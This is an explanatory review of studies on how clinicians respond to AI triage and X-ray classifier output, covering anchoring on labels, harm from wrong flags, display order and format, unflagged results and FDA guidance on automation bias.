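Emergency doctors were seeing labelled patients long before AI triage. The triage nurse writes down why a patient has come, and the doctor usually reads that note first. The note should influence the doctor only as far as it is evidence about the patient's illness. Researchers need to know the patients' outcomes to find out whether it has more influence than that.

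### When the triage note names a disease

In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) analysed 108,019 emergency visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018 by patients with heart failure who arrived short of breath. Heart failure often causes breathlessness, but pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, can cause it too, and doctors rarely find one unless they test for it. In 4.1% of visits, the nurse's note on why the patient had come mentioned heart failure.

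| | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Ly and colleagues found that when the note mentioned heart failure, doctors tested about a third fewer patients for embolism, a difference of 4.6 percentage points, and the patients they did test waited 15.5 minutes longer. These figures are adjusted for the severity of the patients' heart failure, several risk factors for embolism and other characteristics, and in effect compare visits to the same doctor. After 30 days, embolism was about equally common whether or not the note mentioned heart failure, so the note seems to have been nearly worthless as evidence about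 embolism and a poor reason to test less.

The 30-day figure includes diagnoses made during the visit. Assuming that a missed embolism keeps causing symptoms until someone finds it, doctors found about one embolism in five during the visit if the note did not mention heart failure, and one in 15 if it did. The evidence for late diagnosis is weaker than the evidence for reduced testing, though. Before adjustment, doctors diagnosed an embolism in 0.05% of the roughly 4,400 visits with a heart failure note, or about two patients. At the other group's rate, they would have diagnosed about 11.

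Something other than the note may have influenced the doctors. A patient who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" probably tells the doctor the same thing, and the doctor may be responding to the patient. The doctor may also have noticed signs the database did not record, such as swelling in both legs, which suggests heart failure. Coughing up blood can be a sign of embolism, and the doctor may have noticed that the patient was not doing so. Patients with a heart failure note had more severe heart failure on average, and fewer recorded risk factors for embolism.

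If such unrecorded signs had made an embolism less likely, fewer of these patients should have had one within 30 days. This argument is good but incomplete, because the 30-day figure includes clots that formed after the visit, which may be more common in sicker patients. The figure is also compatible with a risk up to a fifth lower in the group with the note.

This study is only indirect evidence about AI triage, because no software was involved. The nurse's note came from a conversation with the patient, whereas a classifier's flag comes from an image and has an accuracy that a hospital can measure. The note also named a disease, which a triage level does not. The patients had an average age of 72, and 97.5% were men. The study does show how an accurate label can do harm, since all these patients had heart failure, as the note said.

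### Emergency doctors with a classifier's results

Lyell, Dinh and colleagues (2025) ran a large experiment on how emergency doctors use a chest X-ray classifier. The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors' accuracy on chest x-rays* reports that 200 doctors each assessed 18 written cases with X-rays, drawn from a bank of 49. The doctors came from five emergency departments in Sydney, according to Thomson's *The Sydney Hospital Using AI to Improve Diagnoses Under Pressure* (2025). They had the AI's help with a random half of their cases. The AI was Annalise, the product that the year-long NHS trial tested.

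The AI raised the share of correct diagnoses by 5.9 percentage points, or one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. It raised the share of correct management decisions by 3.2 points, or one extra correct decision for every 31 patients, so only about half of the improvement in diagnosis carried over to management. Doctors with around three years' practice improved the most, by 11.8 points.

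Dinh told Thomson that an emergency doctor reads 30 or 40 chest X-rays in a shift, so the AI might prevent two wrong diagnoses. This estimate assumes ordinary patients are as hard to diagnose as the ones in the experiment. The researchers took their cases from the emergency medicine curriculum, which covers important conditions such as aortic dissection and pneumothorax, so the AI would probably prevent fewer wrong diagnoses in a real shift.

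Each doctor's 18 X-rays also included four on which the AI was known to miss something or raise a false alarm. Thomson does not say how the doctors did on those four. The funder's summary, Digital Health CRC's *Evaluating the impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for chest radiograph interpretation*, mentions "important safety considerations" about incorrect findings but gives no figures. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, note that the AI did not always influence the Sydney doctors in the right direction.

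Wrong output could have done considerable harm without making the average negative. If it lowered the doctors' scores by 10 percentage points on the four difficult X-rays, a gain of 10.4 points on the other 14 would still have left them 5.9 points ahead overall. The average gain at a real hospital therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong there, which may differ from the four times in 18 that the researchers chose.

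### What a correct flag did to CT orders

Cırıl and colleagues studied how emergency doctors respond when the AI is right. In April 2026, 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye, about half of them general practitioners, looked at 20 chest X-rays online. Five X-rays showed a large pneumothorax, five showed a subtle one and ten showed none, all confirmed by CT. The doctors first said whether they thought there was a pneumothorax. They then saw the output of hChestXR, the tool that Damar and Yaman had compared with one emergency doctor at the same hospital, and said whether they would order a CT scan. The researchers used only X-rays that the tool had read correctly, so the study can't show whether these doctors would also have followed a false positive.

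The main result is that CT orders rose from 8.1% of responses before the AI to 26.7% after it, but the questions before and after were different. Before seeing the AI's output, doctors could answer that there was a pneumothorax, that there wasn't, or that they were unsure and would order a CT. The researchers counted only the last answer as a CT order, so a doctor who spotted the pneumothorax and meant to confirm it by CT counted as not ordering one. If that doctor then chose "I was going to anyway and still would", the researchers recorded a switch to CT, although the doctor had not changed their mind.

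The published totals make it possible to work out how often this could have happened. For the subtle pneumothoraces, the responses break down as follows:

| First answer | Responses | CT ordered after the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present | 633 | 241 |
| Pneumothorax absent | 339 | 211 |
| Not sure, would order a CT | 183 | 138 |
| Total | 1,155 | 590 |

More than half of the 452 apparent switches to CT in the first two rows came from doctors who had already found the pneumothorax. The problem is even clearer for large pneumothoraces. Doctors found 93% of these without help, yet CT orders rose from 2% to 30%. By the same arithmetic, about 300 of the 325 switches came from doctors who had already seen the pneumothorax.

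The figure of 62.2% is more informative, as it is the share of responses (211 of 339) in which a doctor first saw no subtle pneumothorax and then ordered a CT after the correct flag. But some of these doctors may have wanted a CT for another reason, such as chest pain that the X-ray did not explain. There was also no comparison group that looked at the X-ray a second time without the AI, and some people notice more on a second look.

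Cırıl and colleagues also report that the share of subtle pneumothoraces "captured" rose from 55% to 85%. The first figure counts only the doctors who said that there was a pneumothorax. The second also counts those who ordered a CT after seeing the flag, including 138 who had already wanted one before seeing it. If doctors who wanted a CT are counted in both figures, the rise is from 71% to 85%.

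About 30% of responses were inconsistent, as when a doctor reported a pneumothorax but then said the AI had made them drop the CT. Without those responses, the overall rise in CT orders shrinks from 18.6 percentage points to 5.1. The rise for subtle pneumothoraces is still substantial, also at 18.6 points, while the rise for X-rays without a pneumothorax almost disappears. Correct flags probably do prompt emergency doctors to scan patients whose pneumothorax they had missed, but the effect is much smaller than the headline result suggests. This is consistent with earlier work by Rudolph and colleagues, cited by Cırıl and colleagues, in which AI raised the area under the curve for pneumothorax from 0.846 to 0.974 among trainees who were not radiologists.

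### When the advice is wrong

To measure the harm wrong output does, researchers have to show it to doctors on purpose. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 internal and emergency physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Six suggestions were accurate and two were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

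The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to the participants' diagnoses. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer if they thought it came from an AI, but they relied on it just as much. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whoever they thought had given it, although Cırıl and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that the AI label itself did so. These findings make it more plausible that the heart failure result would also apply to labels produced by software.

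Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% made the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and 17% rejected the advice both times. Among radiologists, both figures were 28%. Gaube and colleagues call doctors who were wrong both times "susceptible", which implies a trait, but chance could produce nearly the same results. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of getting each of these cases wrong, 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. Radiologists as a group did resist wrong advice better, but two cases per doctor are too few to predict which individuals will be misled.

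There was also no group without advice, so some of these diagnoses would have been wrong anyway. A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) has the same limitation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

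The drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Separating the two requires readings made without any suggestion. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) collected these in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to judge X-rays of arms and hands before and after seeing the output of an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations.

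| Readers | AI's answer | Correct before AI | Correct after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Right | 44% | 57% |
| Students | Wrong | 59% | 49% |
| Qualified | Right | 51% | 65% |
| Qualified | Wrong | 69% | 64% |

Wrong AI output lowered the students' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by about 4. Both groups had started out more accurate on the examinations that the AI got wrong. The last column therefore shows nearly the same accuracy for the qualified radiographers when the AI was right (65%) and when it was wrong (64%), even though correct output had improved their answers considerably and wrong output had worsened them somewhat.

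The experiment is a weak guide to the size of these effects in a hospital. Each participant received only three examinations, 43% of participants used a mobile phone, and the differences in accuracy between students and qualified radiographers were not statistically significant. Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's answer, which may have reduced the AI's influence.

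### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

A doctor can read an X-ray correctly and still do what the AI's label suggests. In the Sydney experiment, management improved less than diagnosis. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap when the AI was wrong. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional, text-only breast cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was deliberately wrong in half of the 300 assessments. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then decided what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

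With a wrong estimate, the share of correct management decisions fell from 84% to 67%, and that of correct categories from 73% to 62%. Only the drop in correct management decisions was statistically significant. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that residents can still interpret the findings independently even when they no longer decide independently what to do.

That is an important possibility for an emergency department, but the evidence for it is slight. The two drops differ by only nine responses out of 150. The researchers also report that, when the AI was wrong, 19% of the residents who chose the right category changed their management to follow the AI, while residents combined a wrong category with the right management in only 4% of assessments. The 4% figure is inconsistent with the researchers' own totals. They count 101 correct management decisions and 93 correct categories,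 and at least 18 of those categories went with wrong management. At most 75 assessments therefore had both right, so at least 26 (17%) must have combined a wrong category with the right management.

The results for experience are much clearer. Residents in their first three years managed 77% of cases correctly when the AI's estimate was right, but only 45% when it was wrong. Among those in their fourth and fifth years, the figure barely changed, from 91% to 89%. When the AI wrongly gave a cancer a lower risk, the less experienced residents managed 48% of cases correctly, compared with 92% when its estimate was right.

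The residents often doubted the AI's estimate when it was wrong. Their median confidence in it was 4 out of 5 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong, and even the early residents' confidence fell to 3. Gaube and colleagues found that doctors were also less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. So a doctor who follows a wrong flag may well have doubts about it. Mrs Hale's doctor, for example, could feel that her back pain doesn't fit a collapsed lung and still treat her for one.

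### How much weight, and under what pressure

In the experiments described so far, a doctor either followed the AI or didn't, but numerical estimates can show how far an AI shifts a doctor's judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 pictures of tissue. The experts did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. Half of the pictures had a time limit.

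One common measure of how much someone relies on advice is the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The weight pathologists give an AI's estimate is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt it. If a pathologist first says 30%, the AI says 50% and the pathologist settles on 40%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model and found that the AI's estimate had almost as much influence as the pathologist's own first estimate, which they call an anchoring effect. But they also cite work that treats a weight of 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own view. The AI also improved the pathologists' accuracy overall. Almost equal weights are therefore poor evidence of bias unless the AI was clearly worse than the pathologists.

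Two other results are better evidence of harm. In about 7% of cases, a pathologist who had been right without AI help accepted a wrong estimate from the AI. Some of these reversals might have happened anyway, because people rarely give identical estimates two weeks apart, but the rate fits the 6% to 11% found in earlier studies of other medical tasks. The time limit made pathologists rely more on the AI, and the reversed estimates ended up further from the truth, though reversals were no more frequent. Emergency doctors nearly always work under time pressure, so tests without a time limit may understate how much a wrong label affects their judgement.

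### Four commercial tools on consecutive patients

Most of these experiments used far more AI errors, or far more abnormal images, than a hospital would see. Lemke and colleagues (2026), at the Technical University of Munich, came closer to ordinary practice. According to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*, they used chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the cases five times, once unaided and once with each of four commercial AI tools, with 14 days between sessions. They looked for five abnormalities, including pneumothorax and masses in the mediastinum.

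None of the tools consistently made the radiologists more accurate. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because the radiologist reported more abnormalities that weren't there. With five radiologists, four tools and five abnormalities, there were 100 combinations, so a few of these drops in accuracy could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to explain the lack of any general improvement.

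Three of the five radiologists read faster with AI, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four of the five felt more confident. Some also asked for a senior colleague's opinion less often. Their accuracy had not improved, so the AI may have removed a check without providing a better one. An experiment described by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues suggests that such confidence can come from trust in the AI. Ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. With AI, they changed their category in 10% of readings and their confidence in 19%, usually becoming more confident. When only their confidence changed, the reason they gave 83% of the time was trust in the AI, not a second look at the finding.

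The Munich readers were radiologists, who had less to gain than emergency doctors, so the Munich result does not necessarily conflict with the gains in Sydney. The reference standard may also have hidden some benefit. Lemke and colleagues relied on the final clinical reports, supplemented by CT where available, so a real nodule missing from both would have counted as a false alarm.

### Rare abnormalities among X-rays labelled normal

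AI triage can also make readers miss more, even without giving them advice, by changing the mix of X-rays they see. People miss something more often when it is rare, such as a weapon in a luggage scanner, than when it is common. Psychologists who study visual search call this the prevalence effect.

Sorting X-rays by AI label can greatly change the proportion of abnormal ones a radiologist sees. In the NHS trial of Annalise, about 47% of all chest X-rays were abnormal, but only about 340 of the 12,422 that the AI labelled normal were, or one in 37. A radiologist who reads those X-rays as a separate list could easily begin to look less carefully, because so few are abnormal.

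Part of the change in judgement would be justified. Suppose a faint shadow is ten times as common in abnormal X-rays as in normal ones. In the full list, it raises the chance of an abnormality from 47% to 90%. Among X-rays labelled normal, it raises the chance from 2.7% to 22%. A radiologist who reports only what is more likely than not would mention the shadow in the first case and leave it out in the second, with no error of reasoning. If the shadow could be a cancer, 22% is still far too high to ignore. The difference in probability does not justify stopping the search before seeing the shadow.

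In the silent NHS trial, radiologists found those 340 abnormalities with all the X-rays still mixed together. If sorting the X-rays made them miss 20% of these, they would miss 68, including about six of the 31 that the expert reviewers judged clinically significant. The 20% is only an illustration, because no published experiment seems to have measured the prevalence effect with AI triage. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used equal numbers of benign, intermediate and malignant cases partly to reduce the effect, and did not measure it. Half of the X-rays that Cırıl and colleagues used showed a pneumothorax, a far higher proportion than any emergency doctor sees.

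A higher miss rate among X-rays labelled normal would not be enough to show the effect, because the software has already removed the obvious abnormalities, leaving the hardest ones, and radiologists who see the label may trust it. An experiment would have to place the same difficult X-rays in lists with many and with few abnormal ones, showing the label in some lists and hiding it in others. LungIMPACT might offer an easier way to look for the effect, because prioritisation pushed X-rays labelled normal towards the end of the list on randomly chosen days.

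### Following wrong labels and ignoring right ones

Experience protects against wrong AI results in nearly all of these experiments, though never completely. Wrong results harmed the performance of inexperienced radiologists, early residents and students more than that of their senior colleagues, and less experienced pathologists relied more on the AI. Emergency doctors were also more vulnerable than radiologists, probably because they are worse at telling good advice from bad. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while internal and emergency physicians rated it only 0.4 points lower. Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied less on the AI.

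Dusunceli Atman and colleagues warn, plausibly, that senior doctors may be the most likely to dismiss correct alerts, but their experiment did not test this. In the clearest example of neglect, an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists gave an AI's result about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This shows that specialists can underuse an AI, but not that they do so more than junior doctors.

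The Turkish survey suggests the opposite. Its published totals imply that, among doctors who initially missed a subtle pneumothorax, 41% of general practitioners' responses still did not include a CT order after the correct flag, compared with 25% for emergency medicine residents and 21% for specialists. Some of these doctors may have accepted the flag but seen no need for a CT, so the figures are an inexact measure of how often doctors disregarded it. Rainey and colleagues' findings are compatible with this. Qualified radiographers said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds 19% of the time, compared with 33% for students, but they gained at least as much when it was right, so they seem to have been more selective but no more stubborn.

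Whether following wrong labels or ignoring correct ones does more harm depends on the tool. Suppose 500 patients have a pneumothorax, and an emergency doctor working alone would find 350 of them. Suppose also that he acts on 60% of correct flags for pneumothoraces he would have missed, which is close to the figure from the Turkish survey, and that when the software wrongly labels an X-ray normal, he misses 20% of the pneumothoraces he would otherwise have found. Assume that his errors and the software's are independent.

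| | Software finds 90% | Software finds 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Missed because he ignored a correct flag | 54 | 27 |
| Missed because he trusted a false normal label | 7 | about 39 |
| Found in total | 424 | 352 |

With the better software, ignoring correct flags does much more harm than trusting the normal label, though the table leaves out the unnecessary scans that false flags cause. With the weaker software, trusting the normal label does more harm, and it cancels almost all of the benefit. A sensitivity of 45% matches the Tokyo classifier's result for small pneumothoraces in patients lying down, and Cırıl and colleagues cite a comparison of four commercial tools in which sensitivity for small pneumothoraces ranged from 9% to 86%. A doctor with the weaker software would gain more from continuing to search unflagged X-rays than from learning to trust the flags.

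## Choosing when and how clinicians see the AI result

A hospital usually can't change how accurate its software is, but it can often choose when the result appears and what it looks like. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three arrangements for reading images. In second-reader use, the doctor reads the image alone and then again with the AI's result. In concurrent use, the doctor sees the image and the result together. In first-reader use, the AI picks out candidates and the doctor reviews them. Many approved products are second readers, but the article describes concurrent use as suitable for emergencies because it is fast.

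### Reading before or after the AI

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared concurrent and second-reader use among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start. The other eight recorded their answers first, then saw the AI's results and could revise.

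| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
| Images for which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

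(*Only for findings on which experts usually agree.)

The radiologists who read first resisted wrong output slightly better, but mainly because they ignored the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The AI alone was 94% accurate, so changing more answers would probably have improved their results. In the table, showing the AI's results at once gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong, so it helps overall if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. These differences are very uncertain because there were only 19 readers, and the calculation gives equal weight to missed findings and false alarms.

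The experiment also shows how much a flag influences radiologists beyond the score behind it. The screen gave the AI's confidence in each finding as a percentage and added a red triangle at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the AI result together with the X-ray reported 48% of the findings that scored just above 60% and 20% of those just below. Those who read the X-ray first reported 40% and 25%. Because this second group rarely changed an answer after seeing the AI result, their 15-point gap must mostly reflect real differences between the X-rays. The triangle therefore seems to account for roughly the other 13 points of the first group's 28-point gap.

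For findings that needed immediate care, showing the AI's results at once barely changed how often radiologists agreed with a flag (67% versus 65%). This is encouraging for emergency departments, but Fogliato and colleagues added the analysis after seeing their main results.

In later work with language models, doctors were readier to change their minds. Everett, Bunning and colleagues' randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), gave 70 American physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%, and those who answered before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. It averaged 631 seconds per case and the other group 688, a difference that could also be chance.

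The physicians who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps then rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They may have revised more than the veterinary radiologists because the AI wrote out where it agreed and disagreed with them, and because the procedure made them confirm or change each answer. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again. Martin raises this problem with the data on 227 radiologists, 35 of whom had the AI's help only when they reviewed the same 50 cases a second time. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists who diagnosed first all improved on balance with the AI's suggestions, though doctors sometimes abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one.

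Answering first has another drawback if the doctor gives the answer to the AI, because the AI's analysis may then lean towards it. Everett and colleagues saw signs of this even though they had instructed the model to analyse the case alone first. The title of a later paper, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), describes the same problem. It doesn't arise with a classifier that receives only the X-ray, but it could with a triage assistant built on a language model.

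If the AI goes first, clinicians who check its result can miss its errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader made the final decision on each mammogram. That decision was correct for 85.0% of mammograms when a radiologist had read them first and 80.8% when the AI had. This AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and the second readers removed only some of them. The researchers estimate that, in ordinary screening, 208 of every 1,000 women would be called back with the AI as first reader, compared with 168 with a radiologist.

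### A first reading after the AI has placed the patient

A doctor's first reading is independent of the AI only if the doctor doesn't already know the AI's result. If Mrs Hale's hospital had hidden the flag until her doctor recorded his reading, staff would still have moved her to a monitored bed because of it, and he could have inferred the flag from finding her there.

A doctor can infer a lot about the AI result from a patient's bed. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 20 had a pneumothorax, and the classifier flagged 67 patients, 18 of them correctly. Suppose the department gives a monitored bed to every flagged patient and, for other reasons, to one in ten of the rest. Those beds hold about 160 patients, 18 of whom have a pneumothorax. A doctor who knows only that a patient is in a monitored bed should therefore put the chance of pneumothorax at 11% instead of 2%. If he mistakes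 the 11% for an estimate independent of the AI and multiplies the odds by 18 when he sees the flag, he reaches 70% instead of the correct 27%.

The radiologist doesn't see the bed, but may notice that the X-ray has moved to the top of the list. Hiding the flag from everyone until somebody has read the X-ray would solve the problem, but it would remove the reason for having AI triage.

A department could instead ask the doctor to take the patient's history and write down the main possibilities before opening the X-ray. Mrs Hale's doctor would then have heard about her back pain before he saw the flag, and would probably have listed aortic dissection. None of these experiments tested that order. Doctors would also have to abandon it when a patient is deteriorating, since a tension pneumothorax needs immediate treatment.

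### Arrows, reasons and error rates

Besides a bare flag, the software can show a score, a mark on the image, a written reason or its error rate. The most relevant experiment on marks is *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up to the 2021 experiment on wrong advice. In it, 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists each reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of the X-rays were meant to have arrows pointing to the abnormality. The arrows raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. The radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

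All the suggested diagnoses were correct, so the researchers counted every agreement as a right answer. Arrows that made doctors more likely to agree with any advice, right or wrong, would have produced the same result. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice on purpose, because one obvious mistake among eight cases might have led participants to dismiss the rest of the advice. They acknowledge that how explanations affect doctors' responses to wrong advice needs more research, and they cite earlier work in which case-by-case explanations made doctors rely more on advice even when it was incorrect.

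A mark can help a doctor find what the software reacted to, but the doctor still has to identify it. An arrow on Mrs Hale's X-ray would have pointed to a real line near the top of her lung. To reject the flag, her doctor would have had to recognise the line as a fold of skin, and he might have spent less time looking at the mediastinum. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), a small pilot study, found that boxes drawn around suspected abnormalities made radiologists take longer over chest X-rays. The researchers describe the radiologists as finding quickly and then verifying thoroughly. Marks may therefore not save time, even when they speed up the search.

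Another approach is to make the advice less directive, so that doctors have to think for themselves. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians and six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AI's advice on fluids and blood-pressure drugs was often poor in these cases. A panel of experts had rated every possible treatment in advance.

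| What the physician saw | Best treatment chosen | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The most directive format did best, although its advantage is statistically clear only over the format that showed options to avoid. Physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as a different amount of fluid, and these treatments were much better than those further away. Several said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians were still about as likely to choose the recommended treatment when it was poor as when it was good.

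This result probably applies better to triage levels than to X-ray flags. A nurse who doubts a recommended level 3 can choose level 2, but a doctor deciding whether a lung has collapsed has no intermediate answer to choose. A doctor who doubts the flag can order a scan, but that checks the advice rather than improving it.

There is less evidence about the effect of telling clinicians how reliable the tool is. In Kovach and colleagues' age-guessing experiment, telling people the AI's accuracy barely affected how they used its predictions. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a newer design for mammograms that shows how reliable each AI reading is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%. Those figures don't show whether radiologists rejected more of the AI's wrong readings. The sample was probably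 also very different from an ordinary screening population, in which fewer than 1% of women have cancer and calling every mammogram normal would give a negative predictive value above 99%.

If a hospital displays an error rate, it should show the predictive value (for example, "about half of these flags are right") rather than the specificity.

### What an absent flag means

An X-ray may have no flag because every score was below its threshold, the tool doesn't look for the disease in question, the software couldn't process the image, or the result hasn't arrived. Many screens look the same in all four cases.

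| Screen shows | What it should mean | How a doctor may misread it |
|---|---|---|
| "Normal" | No finding on the hospital's list passed its threshold | Nothing is wrong with this chest |
| "Not assessed" | The software gave no score | The disease is unlikely |
| Nothing | Any of the four reasons | The software looked and found nothing |

In the table of 1,000 X-rays, 5% showed a critical finding, but only 0.55% of those the software scored and did not flag did. Suppose the software also fails to process one X-ray in ten, at random, and the screen is blank both for these and for the unflagged ones. The chance that an X-ray with a blank screen shows a critical finding then almost doubles, to about 1%. More than half of the unflagged critical findings are on X-rays the software never scored, where the risk is still 5%. With a "not processed" message, the doctor could identify those X-rays.

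The problem is worse for a disease outside the tool's scope. If the tool doesn't assess the mediastinum, the absence of a flag leaves a 3% chance of aortic dissection at about 3%, but the word "normal" suggests that the chance has fallen. A better message would list what the software did and didn't check, for example "no pneumothorax or fracture flagged; aorta not assessed". But few clinicians would read a list of 124 findings. A hospital could show only the few that matter for the patient's main complaint, but somebody would have to decide which those are.

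Doctors may not treat a withheld prediction as neutral, even when the accompanying message is clearly worded. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 259 clinicians decided on treatment for hospital patients who were short of breath. Seeing the AI's wrong predictions made their decisions less accurate. For another group, the software hid those predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Accuracy partly recovered, but these clinicians left more patients without a needed treatment than clinicians working without AI did.

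The clinicians had all ticked a box confirming that the model might or might not have predicted the condition. Even so, many may have taken seeing no AI result as a weak "no". The effect was strongest among clinicians who hadn't used AI in their work. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference.

Radiologists using an AI tool for pulmonary embolism in routine practice kept looking at scans it had not flagged. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that they agreed with 84.1% of the tool's flags and 97.2% of its negative results. With an average diagnosis rate of about 12%, these figures imply that roughly a fifth of the embolisms they diagnosed were on unflagged scans. Some of those diagnoses may have been wrong, but the radiologists could not have made them without looking at the unflagged scans.

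### Wording at handover

The next clinician often gets the AI result from a colleague, who can easily turn "flagged for pneumothorax" into "the pneumothorax in bed four". This change in wording could narrow what the doctor looks for, as triage notes that mentioned heart failure seem to have done in the study by Ly and colleagues.

A nurse handing over Mrs Hale could say that she has had sudden chest pain since ten past three, that the AI flagged a possible collapsed lung, that no radiologist has looked yet, and that she is in a monitored bed only because of the flag. This handover starts with the symptom, which stays true whatever the diagnosis. From it, the doctor also knows not to count the bed as separate evidence.

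Ly and colleagues compared nurses' ordinary notes, so their study can't show that rewording a note would change what doctors do. Leaving out the suspected diagnosis would also be a mistake, because a flag is evidence and a team that has to drain a collapsed lung within minutes needs to be told what is suspected. For a triage level, the equivalent is to pass on the risk and the reason for it, such as "level 3, but on insulin and with sudden pain", since a doctor who sees only the number has no reasoning to question.

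### Urgent decisions and US guidance

American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, traces the exemption to a 2016 act of Congress. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version, gives the current interpretation. To be exempt, software must meet four criteria. One is that it does not analyse medical images, which rules out every chest X-ray classifier. Another is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

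The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can't meet the criterion on independent review, because the user is unlikely to have time for such a review. Software that recommends a triage level from a patient's complaint and vital signs would therefore probably count as a device, even if it explains its recommendations well. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, give a similar example in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* of software that analyses patient information and sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis. Device status puts software under FDA oversight but doesn't prohibit it.

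The guidance describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias: following incorrect advice, and failing to act because no prompt appeared. It states that automation bias increases in urgent situations because users lack time to consider other information. This claim is plausible, but the guidance cites only a 2004 aeronautics conference paper for it. The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues only partly supports the claim, because a time limit made the errors larger but no more frequent. The experiments on reading order didn't vary time pressure. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each case, at least twice as long as a triage nurse has.

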